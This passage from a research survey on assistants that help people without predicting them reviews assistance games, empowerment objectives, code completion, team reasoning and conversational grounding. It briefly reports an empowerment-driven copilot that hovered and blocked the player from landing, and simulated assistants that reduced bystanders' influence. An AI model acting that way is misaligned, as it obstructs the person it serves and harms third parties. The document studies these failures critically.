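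A standard reinforcement learning method failed here because the assistant's early attempts were mostly wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates prediction from action. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates how well the game will go, as in other game-playing programs. It also predicts which type of block belongs in each position of the finished house and what the person will do next. A search procedure uses these two predictions to try out sequences of moves before choosing the next move.

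With a simulated partner, the assistant built 27 percent of the house and reduced the partner's building actions from 200 to 158. Real players rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human assistant. The AI assistant also learned from corrections. In one case it had built the walls too high, and when the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest of them.

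The method depends on a model of how people build. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 sessions with five people and compared eight such models. Those that assumed people pursue their goal almost perfectly predicted real players poorly. One of them finished 79 percent of a house in three minutes, while people finished 25 percent in the same time. Models that only imitated the recordings predicted individual actions well but built too slowly. A model that combined imitation and planning came closest to real players overall, and the researchers used it to train the final assistant.

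The comparison with other ways of training assistants is less convincing. Laidlaw and colleagues built an equivalent of a code-completion tool, which took the action it expected the person to take next whenever it was confident enough. They then trained it further on sessions with the expert assistant. Players rated the result 1.7 out of 5, and with the simulated partner it built about 3 percent of the house. But it had learned mostly from sessions generated by a model that had imitated 18 recordings, whereas real code-completion tools learn from enormous amounts of human work. The researchers didn't test an assistant trained on human ratings, and they only propose using assistance games for chatbots.

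### Keeping the person's options open

A system that infers goals can infer the wrong one. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that controls four doors. The person wants to go through door C, but the robot infers B and opens only that door. It could have opened both B and C. Opening A would not help because the person can't fit through it, and opening D would add nothing because it leads to the same place as C.

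Empowerment puts a number on this. It measures how much a person's action A influences a later state S⁺ by their mutual information:

I(A; S⁺) = H(S⁺) − H(S⁺ | A)

As before, H is uncertainty. If every door is locked, the person ends up in the corridor whatever they do, and the empowerment is 0 bits. If two doors lead to different rooms and the person is equally likely to choose either, it is 1 bit. With four doors to four rooms it is 2 bits, but with four doors to only two rooms it is still 1. The original definition takes the maximum over all ways of choosing, so it depends on what the person could do, not what they tend to do. Du and colleagues add empowerment, multiplied by a weight, to the robot's ordinary reward.

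They tested the idea on a simulated person walking to a goal across a grid. Heavy blocks surrounded the person, and an assistant could move them but could not see the goal. The table gives results for 100 trials in which the person started in the centre. The average number of steps covers successful trials only.

| Assistant | Reached the goal | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the goal | 100% | 1.91 |
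| Infers it from two candidates, one of them right | 100% | 2.57 |
| Infers it from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.30 |
| Infers it, with every square as a candidate | 50% | 2.27 |
| Maximizes empowerment | 100% | 4.80 |

Inferring the goal worked best when the list of candidate goals was short and included the right one. Otherwise, the assistant sometimes put a block on the goal. The simulated person then waited next to the block, which gave the assistant no new evidence, and neither moved again. An assistant that treated waiting as a clue would probably not have got stuck, so some of the gap between the two methods is due to this particular program. The empowerment method didn't use a list of candidate goals, but the person took longer to reach the goal.

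Du and colleagues also tested the approach with 20 people playing Lunar Lander, a difficult game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags. A computer copilot could override the player's controls. Adding empowerment to the copilot's reward raised the success rate from 17 to 33 percent. True empowerment takes too long to compute during a game, so the researchers instead measured how widely the craft's final positions varied over 10 random continuations. Rewarding that variation encouraged the copilot to keep the craft slow and stable.

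When the empowerment term had too much weight, the copilot hovered and would not let the player land. Landing ends the game and the player's options with it, so an assistant that only preserves options will get in the way of a player who wants to land. The experiment also didn't rule out goal inference. Both copilots earned reward for landing at the right site, which they couldn't see, and received the player's last 20 inputs. Du and colleagues note that this encourages a copilot to infer the site from the inputs. The experiment therefore shows that empowerment helps a system that may also be inferring goals.

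### Effective empowerment

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, changed the definition of empowerment to use the person's actual behaviour instead of the best possible way of choosing, and called the result effective empowerment. If two doors are open and someone takes the left one 90 percent of the time, the original measure is 1 bit and effective empowerment is 0.47 bits. If someone always goes left, effective empowerment is 0 bits whether or not the left door is locked, so an assistant that pursued it alone would gain nothing by unlocking the door.

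Myers and colleagues prove that under certain assumptions effective empowerment E is tied to how well people achieve what they want:

√E ≤ (β / e) × J

J is a person's average reward over possible goals, β measures how reliably the person chooses better actions over worse ones, and e is about 2.718. Rearranging gives J ≥ (e/β)√E, so raising E raises the minimum guaranteed value of J. To double that minimum, the assistant must quadruple E.

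The theorem relies on strong assumptions. The person's possible goals must be spread evenly over every state of the world, and the person must be able to reach any state eventually. Their choices must follow a standard model of noisy rationality, and empowerment must be measured far enough into the future. Real goals are not evenly spread, since most people want to reach the door more than they want to stand in the cupboard. J is also an average over goals, so the theorem guarantees nothing to a particular person with one fixed goal and does not rule out the hovering copilot, for example.

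To estimate effective empowerment, the assistant learns two predictions from recorded interactions. One gives the probability of a later state from the current state and the person's action, and the other leaves the person's action out. The assistant's reward is the logarithm of their ratio,

log [ p(s⁺ | s, a) / p(s⁺ | s) ]

which is large when knowing the person's action changes the expected outcome a lot. With two doors chosen equally often, knowing that the person went left raises the probability of the kitchen from 0.5 to 1, and the ratio contributes 1 bit.

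The researchers tested this in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen, with a partner trained to imitate human players. The assistant scored 72.0, 8.4 and 91.3 in three kitchens, while one that moved at random scored 59.4, 6.0 and 69.3. An assistant that inferred the partner's reward did about as well as random movement in two kitchens and worse in the third. The earlier method of Du and colleagues did about as well as random movement in one kitchen and far worse in the other two. No real people took part. The assistant must also observe the person's actions, which may be difficult outside a game.

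Myers and colleagues describe their learned features as encoding the states a person "may want to reach", given what the person is doing now. That comes close to inferring a goal, but the assistant uses the features to measure how much the outcome depends on the person, not to pick one goal and help them reach it.

### Whose options

Giving someone more influence is not always good for them or for others. Myers and colleagues point out that a family with a new child has fewer choices of holiday, but nobody would want an assistant to stop people from having children for that reason.

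An assistant can also empower its user at the expense of someone else. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, trained assistants to raise one user's effective empowerment in simulated grids that also contained a bystander. The bystander had less influence than with a reference assistant in 27 to 96 percent of the layouts, depending on the conditions. A scheduling assistant that keeps reserving the best meeting rooms for a manager would have the same effect on the manager's colleagues. The assistant can cause this harm without intending to, and would not detect it unless it also estimated the bystander's influence.

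Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose an objective that covers everyone affected and gives most weight to those with the least power. A person's power depends on C_g, the probability that they would attain goal g, discounted for delay, over all the goals they might have:

power = log₂ Σ_g C_g²

Someone who can be sure of attaining any one of eight goals has a power of 3 bits. Squaring the probability of attaining each goal favours reliable options over uncertain ones. The proposal is theoretical so far, with worked examples but no experiments. It matters here mainly because Heitzig and Potham insist that the robot should form no beliefs about anyone's actual goal.

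### Writing the predictable part

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to code completion. These tools often start well and then guess wrongly what the programmer intends, so the programmer has to delete part of the suggestion. Their method, Empower, trains a language model to write the predictable part and stop when the programmer has a real choice to make.

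It takes an existing program, cuts it at a random point, and asks a language model how probable each following token is. It then selects the longest stretch whose cumulative probability stays above a threshold. If η is the limit on surprise, measured in bits, the length of the stretch is the largest i for which

−log₂ p(next i tokens | program so far) < η

This is the same as requiring a cumulative probability above 2^(−η).

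Suppose the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, and the threshold is 0.5, or one bit. The cumulative probabilities are 0.95, 0.86, 0.77 and 0.23. Only the first three are above the threshold, so the assistant learns to write three tokens and stop. Those three might complete the first line of a loop, and the fourth might begin the code for what the loop is supposed to do. The threshold is used only to select the training text. In use, the assistant writes until it produces the stop marker it has learned to place.

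The link to empowerment is an inequality. The influence that a person's next token has on the rest of the program cannot exceed the uncertainty about that token:

I(next token; later text) ≤ H(next token)

Ellis and colleagues estimate the uncertainty from the probability the language model assigns to what the person actually wrote. When a token is easy to predict, the person loses little influence by letting the assistant write it. But a token can be hard to predict and still matter very little. The wording of a comment, for example, may not change any of the code that follows.

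In simulations, Google's Gemma 3 27B stood in for the programmer on 554 competition problems, accepting or rejecting each suggestion and then adding a few tokens. With help from a Llama 3.1 8B model trained with Empower, it solved more than twice as many problems as with the best alternative. Across the assistant models, the average gain over models trained to write a fixed or random number of tokens was 192 percent. All of these models learned from the same programs, so the difference came from where they learned to stop writing.

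Ellis and colleagues then ran a study in which 18 people worked on a programming problem with two assistants, without knowing which was which. One was Empower, and the other was the same Llama model without the training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Fourteen of the 18 (78 percent) said they would rather use Empower. Participants accepted 8.1 percent of Empower's suggestions and 6.2 percent of the other assistant's, a relative difference of 31 percent, and they deleted about a quarter less of the text they had accepted from Empower. Empower also made 38 percent fewer suggestions, about 208 per person compared with 333. Participants therefore accepted roughly 17 suggestions each from Empower and 21 from the other assistant, so most preferred the assistant that wrote less for them and interrupted them less.

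The preference is fairly good evidence that stopping earlier helps, but weaker evidence that empowerment explains why. The simulations used a threshold of η = 0.32, a cumulative probability of about 0.8. The human study used η = 4, a probability of about 0.06, because people in a pilot had preferred that version. With that threshold, the stretch in the example would have included the fourth token, where the programmer had a choice. An assistant trained in this way writes more than what Ellis and colleagues call "the obvious and no more". The trained assistant's suggestions were also about half as long as the other's, and people may simply like short suggestions.

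### What these methods still estimate

All the empowerment methods remove the estimate of what the person wants, and they do so by relying more on other estimates.

| Method | Infers this person's goal | Estimates about behaviour | Estimates about outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistance game | Yes | What a person with each goal would do | Results of both players' actions |
| Du and colleagues, grid experiment | No | Which moves a person can make | Which squares the person could reach |
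| Myers and colleagues | No | How the partner usually acts | Which states follow each action |
| Ellis and colleagues | No | Which text comes next | None; predictability stands in for influence |
| Heitzig and Potham | No | What a person with each goal would do | Chance of attaining each goal |

The working definition of non-predictive collaboration excludes contributions that depend on predictions about the person. Empower seems to plainly fail this test. Ellis and colleagues say it is popular because the model learned to write only while "confident about what the user will type next". The code-completion baseline in Minecraft, which is clearly predictive, relied on the same kind of confidence.

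A defender could reply that these estimates are about people in general. Empower's probabilities come from a language model trained on text by many authors, and the programs it learned from in this study were written by another language model. Heitzig and Potham similarly expect the knowledge about goals that their proposal needs to come mostly from statistical data, so nobody would have to collect data on an individual. On this view the assistant has general knowledge about programmers or pedestrians, as an architect does, but has no beliefs about the particular person it is helping.

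The reply works best for Du and colleagues' grid experiment. The assistant assumed that a person can step into any free neighbouring square, and nothing this person did could change that assumption. Installing a ramp next to some steps likewise requires knowing what people can do, without forecasting who will use it. But such an assumption can be wrong for an individual. The robot in the four-door example had to know that the person could not fit through door A, and a robot that cleared a path over a step would not help somebody in a wheelchair. A robot can learn facts like these by looking or asking, which the working definition allows.

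The reply is much weaker for Empower, because its probabilities depend on the program so far, which this person has written. By the mixture formula for predicting text, that program is evidence about its writer, and the prediction shifts accordingly. When a system applies general data to what one person has done, the result is a forecast about that person. In the same way, an insurer that has never met a customer makes an estimate about her when it looks up her age and postcode in tables for the whole population.

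A better defence of Empower is that much of the text it predicts depends on the programming language and the task. A colon must follow "for i in range(10)", whoever is typing. If the assistant wrote only such text, its contributions would depend on the task and on what the person had written, as the working definition requires. But not all predictable text is like this. A programmer who has named their variables in Spanish will probably continue in Spanish, and an assistant that does the same has either copied a visible pattern or concluded something about the programmer.

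An experiment could separate these cases by removing personal habits, such as unusual names or a preference for one library, from the earlier part of a program without changing what the program does. If the assistant then stopped in the same places and suggested equivalent code, its suggestions would depend on the task. If the suggestions changed, it would have been using the person's habits, though this wouldn't show whether it had modeled the person or only continued a pattern.

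Effective empowerment lies somewhere between these cases, depending on its training data. If an assistant learned from one partner, its estimates would be forecasts of how that individual behaves, even though they contained no goal. The Lunar Lander copilots were of this kind, because Du and colleagues adjusted each one over 50 rounds with the player it was assisting. If an assistant learned from thousands of people and treated them all alike, the case that it does not model the individual would be stronger.

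Heitzig and Potham's proposal comes closest to separating predictions about people in general from predictions about a particular person. Their robot considers what someone would do if they had each possible goal, and it weights all the goals equally, whatever the person has done before. It therefore makes many conditional forecasts but never concludes which goal the person has. Whether this satisfies the working definition depends on the model of behaviour the robot uses. The robot has no expectations specific to this person if the model is the same for everyone, but it does if the model includes the person's habits or limitations, as a model of imperfect human choice well might.

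This restraint has a drawback. Suppose the person in the kitchen has taken out the teapot on each of the last hundred mornings. A robot that gave all goals equal weight would still keep the coffee machine as ready as the kettle until the person told it to stop.

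## How people and agents coordinate with little or no prediction of each other

Two people who make breakfast together every morning rarely discuss who fills the kettle. Each may be predicting what the other is about to do, or they may be keeping to an old arrangement or reacting to what they see, which takes little prediction. Game theorists, philosophers and psychologists have tried to explain this kind of coordination, and they disagree about how much prediction it requires.

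### A game with an obvious answer

In the game Hi-Lo, two players who cannot communicate each choose High or Low. Each gets 2 if both choose High, 1 if both choose Low, and nothing if their choices differ. Almost everybody chooses High, yet standard game theory cannot explain why, as Gold and Colman (2018) show in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*.

In the standard theory, a player chooses the best reply to what she expects her partner to do. If p is the probability that he chooses High, High is worth 2p to her on average and Low is worth 1 − p, so High is better when p is above 1/3. She therefore needs a prediction, but she cannot get one from the rules of the game. His choice depends on what he expects her to do, and he is in the same position. If both expect the same option, whether High or Low, each does best by choosing it.

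A player with no evidence about the partner could set p at 1/2, which makes High worth 1 and Low worth 0.5. Gold and Colman reject this because the partner could follow the same argument and would then be certain to choose High, contradicting the assumption of 1/2. The argument may still describe how some people think. Some psychologists model people as reasoning at different levels, and their simplest strategic reasoner assumes that the partner picks at random. Two such players would both choose High and so coordinate, although each had a false belief about the other.

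Caring about each other doesn't help the players. In Hi-Lo their payoffs are always equal, so a player who values a weighted average of her own payoff and her partner's faces the same numbers as before, and she still has no reason to expect her partner to choose High.

The economists Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach developed a different solution, team reasoning, in which each player asks "what should we do?" instead of "what should I do?", finds the combination of actions that is best for the pair, and does their part in it. *Theories of Team Agency* (Gold and Sugden, 2007) sets out the premises of this inference. If it is common knowledge that everyone in a group thinks of the group as a single agent, that everyone wants the best result for it, and that one combination of actions is uniquely best, then each member should do their part in that combination. In Hi-Lo the best combination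 is for both players to choose High, and the step from the premises to that choice doesn't use p.

### What a team reasoner still has to believe

Team reasoning may still depend on a prediction, as one of its premises. A player who does her part for the team gets nothing if her partner chooses Low, so it matters to her whether he reasons as she does. Bacharach's theory therefore includes a probability, ω, that any given player will see the game as a problem for "us". Team reasoners then choose what gives the team the best average result, allowing for the chance that the partner isn't a team reasoner.

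How much this probability matters depends on the game. In a common version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players who cooperate get 3 each and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. A team reasoner who wants the largest total for the pair can cooperate without predicting her partner's choice, because her cooperating raises the total from 5 to 6 if he cooperates and from 2 to 5 if he defects. Gold and Colman point out that she would cooperate even if ω were 0 and she expected to get nothing herself.

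In Hi-Lo, a player's best choice depends on what her partner does. If he is more than two-thirds likely to choose Low, the pair does better on average if she chooses Low too. Team reasoning therefore requires a prediction about the partner unless one action is best for the team whatever the partner does.

That belief requires much less knowledge of the partner than a forecast from their habits or character. It can be the same for any partner, and the partner can supply it by saying so. Sugden (2003), in *The logic of team reasoning*, makes acting as a team member conditional on assurance that the others have endorsed the same principle. According to Gold and Colman, a public announcement or an existing convention could give this assurance. An assistant that asked "shall we work through this together?" and got a yes would have the assurance from what the person said, which the working definition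 of non-predictive collaboration allows. Relying on a convention is closer to prediction, because the evidence for a convention is how people have behaved before.

It is hard to tell from choices alone whether people reason as a team or predict their partners, since both lead to High. *Testing team reasoning* (Thom, Afzal and Gold, 2022) uses a harder game that separates team reasoning from simple prediction that assumes a random partner. Two players see the same set of cards, for instance three worth 10 and one worth 9, each in a different random order. They win a card's value only if both choose that card. If both pick a 10, they have a one-in-three chance of matching, which is worth about 3.3 each on average. If both pick the 9, they get 9 each. A player who assumes that her partner picks at random will pick a 10, but a team reasoner will see that the 9 is the only card they can both identify.

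In an online experiment with 632 people, Thom and colleagues tried to strengthen or weaken people's sense of being a team with their partner, for example by having them count words such as "we" or "they" in a passage. This did not have the expected effect, though people who felt closer to their partner were slightly more likely to choose as team reasoners would (a correlation of 0.18). In a second experiment, in a laboratory, people played with either a friend they had brought or a stranger. About 46 percent of strangers followed a team reasoning strategy, compared with 21 percent of friends. Friends' choices depended instead on what they expected their partner to do. Thom and colleagues suggest that friends used their knowledge of each other to predict, and that strangers, lacking that knowledge, reasoned as a team.

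The finding is tentative because the researchers grouped people by strategy only after seeing the results. If it is right, people can coordinate without predicting each other, but they tend to predict when they know their partner well enough to try.

### Being owed an action

Announcing a plan does not always assure others that you will follow it. Two hunters can each go after a stag, which takes both of them, or a hare. They get 9 each if both hunt the stag and 7 each if both hunt hares. If only one hunts the stag, that hunter gets nothing and the other gets 8. The game theorist Robert Aumann argued that a promise to hunt the stag conveys nothing here, because a hunter who meant to hunt hares would also want the other to hunt the stag, which would earn him 8 instead of 7. Aumann's argument is about whether a promise is evidence of what somebody will do. But most people would think that a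 promise also gives the other hunter a right to complain if it is broken.

The philosopher Margaret Gilbert starts from this right. In her *Walking Together* (1990), Jack and Sue are walking side by side, and Jack draws ahead. If they are on a walk together, Sue is entitled to call out, somewhat critically, that he has to slow down. If they merely happen to be walking next to each other, she isn't, even if each wants to stay beside the other and both know it. Gilbert then supposes that each has also told the other about this goal and how they will pursue it. Sue can now expect Jack to keep pace, in the sense that her evidence supports the conclusion that he will. But he still doesn't owe it to her, so she is not entitled to rebuke him if he fails to.

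Gilbert argues in *A Simple Theory of Acting Together* (2022) that the missing element is a joint commitment. On this account, two people form one when each openly expresses readiness to be committed with the other and both know this. Each then owes the other their part, and neither can cancel the commitment alone. Asking "may I join you?" and answering "that would be nice" is usually enough to form one.

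People can owe each other actions they are unlikely to take. Gilbert imagines that Marta and José have agreed to walk to the bank, but neither wants to get there. Marta plans to start a quarrel halfway, and José plans to complain about his knee. Anyone who knew this would predict that they would turn back, yet each still owes it to the other to keep walking.

Prediction and commitment also lead to different responses when something goes wrong. If Jack gets ahead, a partner who relies on prediction revises her estimate of how fast he walks and perhaps speeds up, while one who relies on a commitment treats it as a lapse and asks him to slow down. Asking him to slow down doesn't require her to know anything about Jack beyond what they agreed.

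Some philosophers, including Michael Bratman, dispute Gilbert's account and explain acting together through ordinary personal intentions that fit together, without adding a new kind of commitment. Gilbert replies that an account without joint commitment has trouble explaining why Sue is entitled to rebuke Jack. Joint commitment also has a practical limit, because people can be owed something without knowing whether they will get it. Someone about to lift one end of a piano needs to know that the other person will lift too, and a right to complain afterwards is no substitute. Commitments therefore seem to reduce the need for prediction most where partners can notice a failure early and correct it easily.

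### Settling what words mean

In conversation, people can notice and correct a misunderstanding within seconds. In *Referring as a collaborative process*, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) argue that speakers often present a phrase and see whether the listener accepts it, which is less demanding than choosing words by working out in advance what the listener knows. The listener may accept the phrase by saying "okay" or "right", or by just letting the conversation go on. If the listener asks "which one?", the two of them repair the phrase until both accept it. What they have accepted becomes part of their common ground.

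The researchers tested this with eight pairs of students, separated by a screen. Each student had the same 12 abstract shapes, made from the pieces of a Chinese puzzle. One student, the director, described the shapes in a given order so that the other, the matcher, could put her own set in that order. Each pair did this six times in about 25 minutes, with the same shapes in a new order each time. The pairs misplaced only 2 percent of the shapes.

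On the first round, directors used an average of 41 words and 3.7 turns for each shape. By the sixth, they needed 8 words and about one turn. One director began with "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front" and ended with "the ice skater". In the simplest exchange, the director named a shape and the matcher said something like "okay". This exchange accounted for 18 percent of placements on the first round and 84 percent on the last.

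Directors shortened their descriptions because the pairs had come to rely on names that both had accepted, not only because they were getting better at the task or had fewer shapes left to confuse. If having fewer shapes left were the whole explanation, descriptions would shrink just as fast within the last round as within the first. They shrank by 4.6 words per position in the first round and by only 0.4 in the last. Part of this difference arises because descriptions were much shorter by the last round, but the decline was also smaller in proportion, at about 5 percent of the average length compared with 11 percent in the first. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs also cite an earlier finding that speakers shorten their descriptions over repeated rounds only if the listener can speak in return, which practice alone would not explain.

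Eight pairs is a small sample, but many other studies have found the same pattern. *Coordinating beliefs in conversation* (Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark, 1992) describes a pair whose exchange about one shape shrank from 54 words and six turns to four words and two turns.

The process still involves some expectations. Someone who says "the ice skater" believes that the listener will know which shape it is, and a speaker who doubts it may end on a rising tone, which invites a reply. But directors spoke without first trying to remove all doubt, offering a rough description and relying on the listener's response to show whether it was good enough. On the second round, they immediately found 17 percent of their first attempts inadequate and expanded them, as in "the one that doesn't look like anything. It's kind of like the tree?" By the last round, this fell to 6 percent. *Grounding in communication*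 (Clark and Brennan, 1991) describes how listeners give the speaker evidence of attention and understanding as the conversation proceeds.

A system could build common ground this way and still meet the working definition of non-predictive collaboration. The person has already used or accepted the phrase "the ice skater", so the system can reuse it without guessing about them. It also wouldn't need a lasting model of the person, since it could look the phrase up in the transcript, as Qwen3 8B seemed to do with users' beliefs in Kamdar's experiment.

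### Copying and predicting in dialogue

Pairs might also come to share words without negotiating them. Hearing "ice skater" makes the phrase easier to say, so the listener is likely to use it next. In *Toward a mechanistic psychology of dialogue*, Pickering and Garrod (2004) propose that much of conversation works like this, with partners' words, sentence structures and understanding of the situation becoming aligned largely automatically. They cite experiments in which people who had heard a sentence structure from a partner tended to use it themselves, as people also do with sentences they produce alone. In *Why is conversation so easy?*, Garrod and Pickering (2004) use alignment to explain why people find conversation easier than giving a speech, even though having to listen, plan and take turns at the same time should make it harder.

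On this account, neither partner needs to predict the other, or even think about what the other knows. Critics doubted that it could explain so much. *Is alignment always the result of automatic priming?* (2004) accepts that dialogue needs a psychological mechanism, but argues that automatic copying cannot explain much of what people do in dialogue, and that processes between the automatic and the deliberate must also be involved. In *Is language processing different in dialogue?*, Barr (2004) sees no reason why the first utterance of a conversation and the hundred-and-first should need different theories. Copying also can't explain a good answer, since an answer must add something that the question did not contain.

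Nine years later, the same two psychologists gave prediction a central place. In *An integrated theory of language production and comprehension*, Pickering and Garrod (2013) argue that listeners silently imitate the speaker, work out how they would have produced the same words, and use this to predict what comes next. In one of their examples, a speaker describing a ship says "rows of lifeboats in case, you see", and the listener adds "there was an accident" without a pause, while the speaker is saying "of an accident". A listener who had to understand the speaker before starting to plan a reply could hardly have answered so fast. The average gap between turns in conversation is also close to zero, so listeners must anticipate when a turn will end.

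Other evidence comes from experiments on listening and reading. People who hear "the man ate the" begin to look at the edible things in a picture before they hear the next word. A 2005 experiment seemed to show that people predict the form of words as well as their meaning. Readers saw sentences like "The day was breezy so the boy went outside to fly", which most people would finish with "a kite". When the sentence continued with "an airplane" instead, their brains responded differently as early as the word "an". Since "an" is as easy to understand as "a", this suggested that readers had already predicted a word beginning with a consonant.

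This result has not held up well. Nieuwland and colleagues (2018), in *Large-scale replication study reveals a limit on probabilistic prediction in language comprehension*, repeated the experiment in nine laboratories with 334 people and found the expected difference at the noun, but not at "a" or "an". A further analysis suggested that there may be an effect at "a" or "an", but that it is probably much smaller than the original study reported. The difference at the noun is weaker evidence of prediction, because an unexpected noun may just be harder to fit into the sentence once it appears. The replication therefore weakens the claim that readers routinely predict the sound of coming words, but not the evidence from eye-movement studies, which concern meaning, or from the speed of turn-taking.

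People seem to at least partly forecast each other's next words in conversation. But the forecast in the 2013 theory requires little knowledge of the partner, because the listener mostly asks what she would say next if she were speaking. Pickering and Garrod add that once two people are aligned, this is a good substitute for knowing what the partner would say. Some of this forecasting also helps listeners reply without a pause, since they must know when the speaker will finish. A chatbot that reads typed messages doesn't need to forecast for this purpose, because it receives each message complete.

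### Other people's perspectives

Listeners often fail to consider what the speaker knows. In *Taking Perspective in Conversation* (2000), Boaz Keysar and colleagues tracked people's eye movements while they followed a speaker's instructions to move objects. Some of the objects were hidden from the speaker, who therefore could not have meant them. Listeners considered these objects anyway, and then had to correct themselves. Keysar and colleagues argue that starting from one's own point of view saves effort and usually works.

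Pickering and Garrod expect such lapses, since nobody uses context perfectly, and they cite other studies in which listeners did take account of the speaker's knowledge. The two kinds of result are compatible, because a listener may begin with her own view and adjust it when she notices a conflict, and the speaker can catch what she misses. People would then communicate well with only a partial model of each other, because they can correct many of their misunderstandings as they talk.

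Confirming understanding during a conversation does not work if nobody notices that anything is missing. *Roots and Requirements for Collaborative AI* (Stefik, 2023) adapts a story about a technician who tries to find out by telephone why a customer's wood stove is dripping black fluid. They discuss the fuel and the installation, and each accepts what the other says. When the technician visits, he finds a fishing weight on the air damper, which the customer had added to stop it clinking. "You never asked," the customer says. Neither had considered what the other did not know, and saying "okay" to each other could not have revealed it. An expert who had predicted that customers alter their stoves would have asked.

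Koch and Oulasvirta (2018) argue in *Group Cognition and Collaborative AI* that collaborators need to model each other. They distinguish cooperation, in which people divide a job into parts, from collaboration, in which they work out a shared understanding of the problem. Collaboration, they argue, takes more than common ground because partners must also interpret each other's beliefs and intentions, which lets them predict what the others will do. Their argument is strongest for open-ended problems, such as design, where partners may not know at first what they disagree about. But partners can ask about each other's intentions instead of guessing them. The technician would have avoided many of his difficulties if he had asked whether anyone had changed anything on the stove.

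Partners can also make prediction easier by behaving more regularly. In *Making Oneself Predictable* (2011), Cordula Vesper and colleagues had pairs of people press keys at the same moment or one just after the other, without any rhythm to follow. People timed their presses more consistently than when they did the task alone, and the more consistent pairs were better coordinated. Greater consistency did not have this benefit when two people did separate tasks side by side. A person can use this strategy without predicting anything, but it helps only because the partner forms an expectation and acts on it. Engineers have asked for the same quality in machines. Stefik's list of ten challenges for automated teammates, taken from a 2004 paper by Gary Klein and colleagues, pairs predicting teammates with being predictable oneself.

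An assistant that always laid out its answers in the same order and always announced a change of plan would be predictable in this sense. The user would predict the assistant's behavior, so the assistant could meet the working definition even though the collaboration still involved prediction. This seems a fair reading of the definition, which limits only what the system does.

### Coordination that belongs to the interaction

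All these accounts explain coordination by processes inside one or both partners. The philosophers Hanne De Jaegher and Ezequiel Di Paolo question this in *Participatory Sense-Making* (2007). They belong to the enactive tradition, which holds that living beings think by engaging with their surroundings, and not mainly by building internal models. On their view, an interaction can sustain itself even when neither participant intends it. When two people meet in a narrow corridor, each steps aside, finds the other still in the way, and steps back. They may do this several times, though neither wants to. Their movements combine to produce this pattern, which neither person planned. Davis (2026), who applies the idea to AI systems that draw or write with people, summarizes it in *Interaction-Centered Intelligence* as the claim that interaction can be partly autonomous and can itself be part of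 thinking, so a collaboration cannot always be reduced to separate processes in each participant. Good collaboration would then depend more on timing and mutual adjustment than on how well either partner predicts the other.

The main objection is that influencing a process is different from being part of it. If both people in the corridor followed a simple rule, such as "step to the side that looks free", they would produce the dance, and we could explain it without saying that the interaction itself was thinking. The enactive view may still be right that researchers would miss the dance if they studied either person alone. That weaker claim is enough here, because it allows two partners who only react to each other to produce organized joint behaviour. But such partners may coordinate badly, as in the corridor, where the dance usually ends when somebody stops or points to one side.

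### Cooking with a stranger

The cooking game Overcooked, in which Myers and colleagues tested an empowering assistant, is also a standard test of how well artificial agents work with partners they have never met. The cooks fetch ingredients, wait for the soup to cook, and then serve it. They score as a team, so neither gains by outdoing the other, but they can block each other's way or both go to fetch the same onion.

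Researchers often train agents for such games by self-play, in which an agent learns by playing with a copy of itself. Because the copy shares all its habits, the pair can settle on any arrangement that works, including one no human would think of. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), Micah Carroll and colleagues found that agents trained this way did very well with themselves but much worse with a model that imitated recorded human play. Agents trained with a human model did significantly better with it. The same pattern appeared with real people, though less strongly. Carroll and colleagues attribute the gains to the agents adapting to the way the human played.

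An agent may not need data about people to work well with them. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), DJ Strouse and colleagues trained a group of agents separately by self-play, so that each developed its own habits, and saved less skilled versions of them from earlier in training. They then trained a new agent to work well with all of them. With human partners, it scored significantly higher than agents trained by self-play and agents trained with a model built from recordings of people. People also strongly preferred it as a partner.

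Human data was therefore unnecessary for these kitchens. It doesn't follow that the agent did without a model of its partner. Strouse and colleagues trained it on a collection of possible partners, and the best way to play with such a collection is usually to work out which kind of partner one has. Let k stand for a kind of partner and h for what has happened in the game so far. The ideal agent chooses the action a with the largest value of

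Σ_k p(k | h) × Q_k(h, a)

where Q_k(h, a) is the score the team can expect after action a if the partner is of kind k. This has the same structure as the mixture formula for predicting text, with kinds of cook in place of kinds of writer.

Suppose that half the training partners prefer to fetch onions and half prefer to carry plates. An onion fetcher goes to the onions first with probability 0.9, and a plate carrier does so with probability 0.2. If a new partner walks to the onions, the probability that they are an onion fetcher is

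(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.45 / 0.55 ≈ 0.82

so the agent should probably get the plates. An agent that learned to respond in this way would be using an inference about its partner and a forecast of what that partner will do next. The knowledge behind both would come from its training partners, who were not human, instead of from records of people.

Training does not guarantee that the agent works like this. It could learn a simpler rule, such as "take whichever job nobody is doing", which responds to what the partner has visibly done without estimating what kind of cook they are. That rule would satisfy the working definition, as would a fixed routine that happens to suit every partner in the collection. Even then, the training partners would have determined which rule or routine the agent learned, so knowledge of partners would have been used in training rather than during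 the game, as with the template in the recursion example.

Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by comparing two games that have reached exactly the same position, with the same pots on the stove and the cooks in the same places, after the partner had acted as an onion fetcher in one and a plate carrier in the other. An agent that only reacts to the state of the kitchen would do the same thing in both, so a difference would show that the agent was using its partner's past behaviour. That could still be a learned response to particular moves. To test for this, the researchers would also need to find the activations that represent the type of partner, change them, and see whether the agent switched jobs.

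## What a collaborator that does not predict the user would require

Predicting a partner usually helps, so even if an agent can cook with a stranger without predicting them, that alone is no reason to build one that doesn't predict. The main reasons for wanting such a collaborator come from research on AI safety.

### Arguments for and against modelling people

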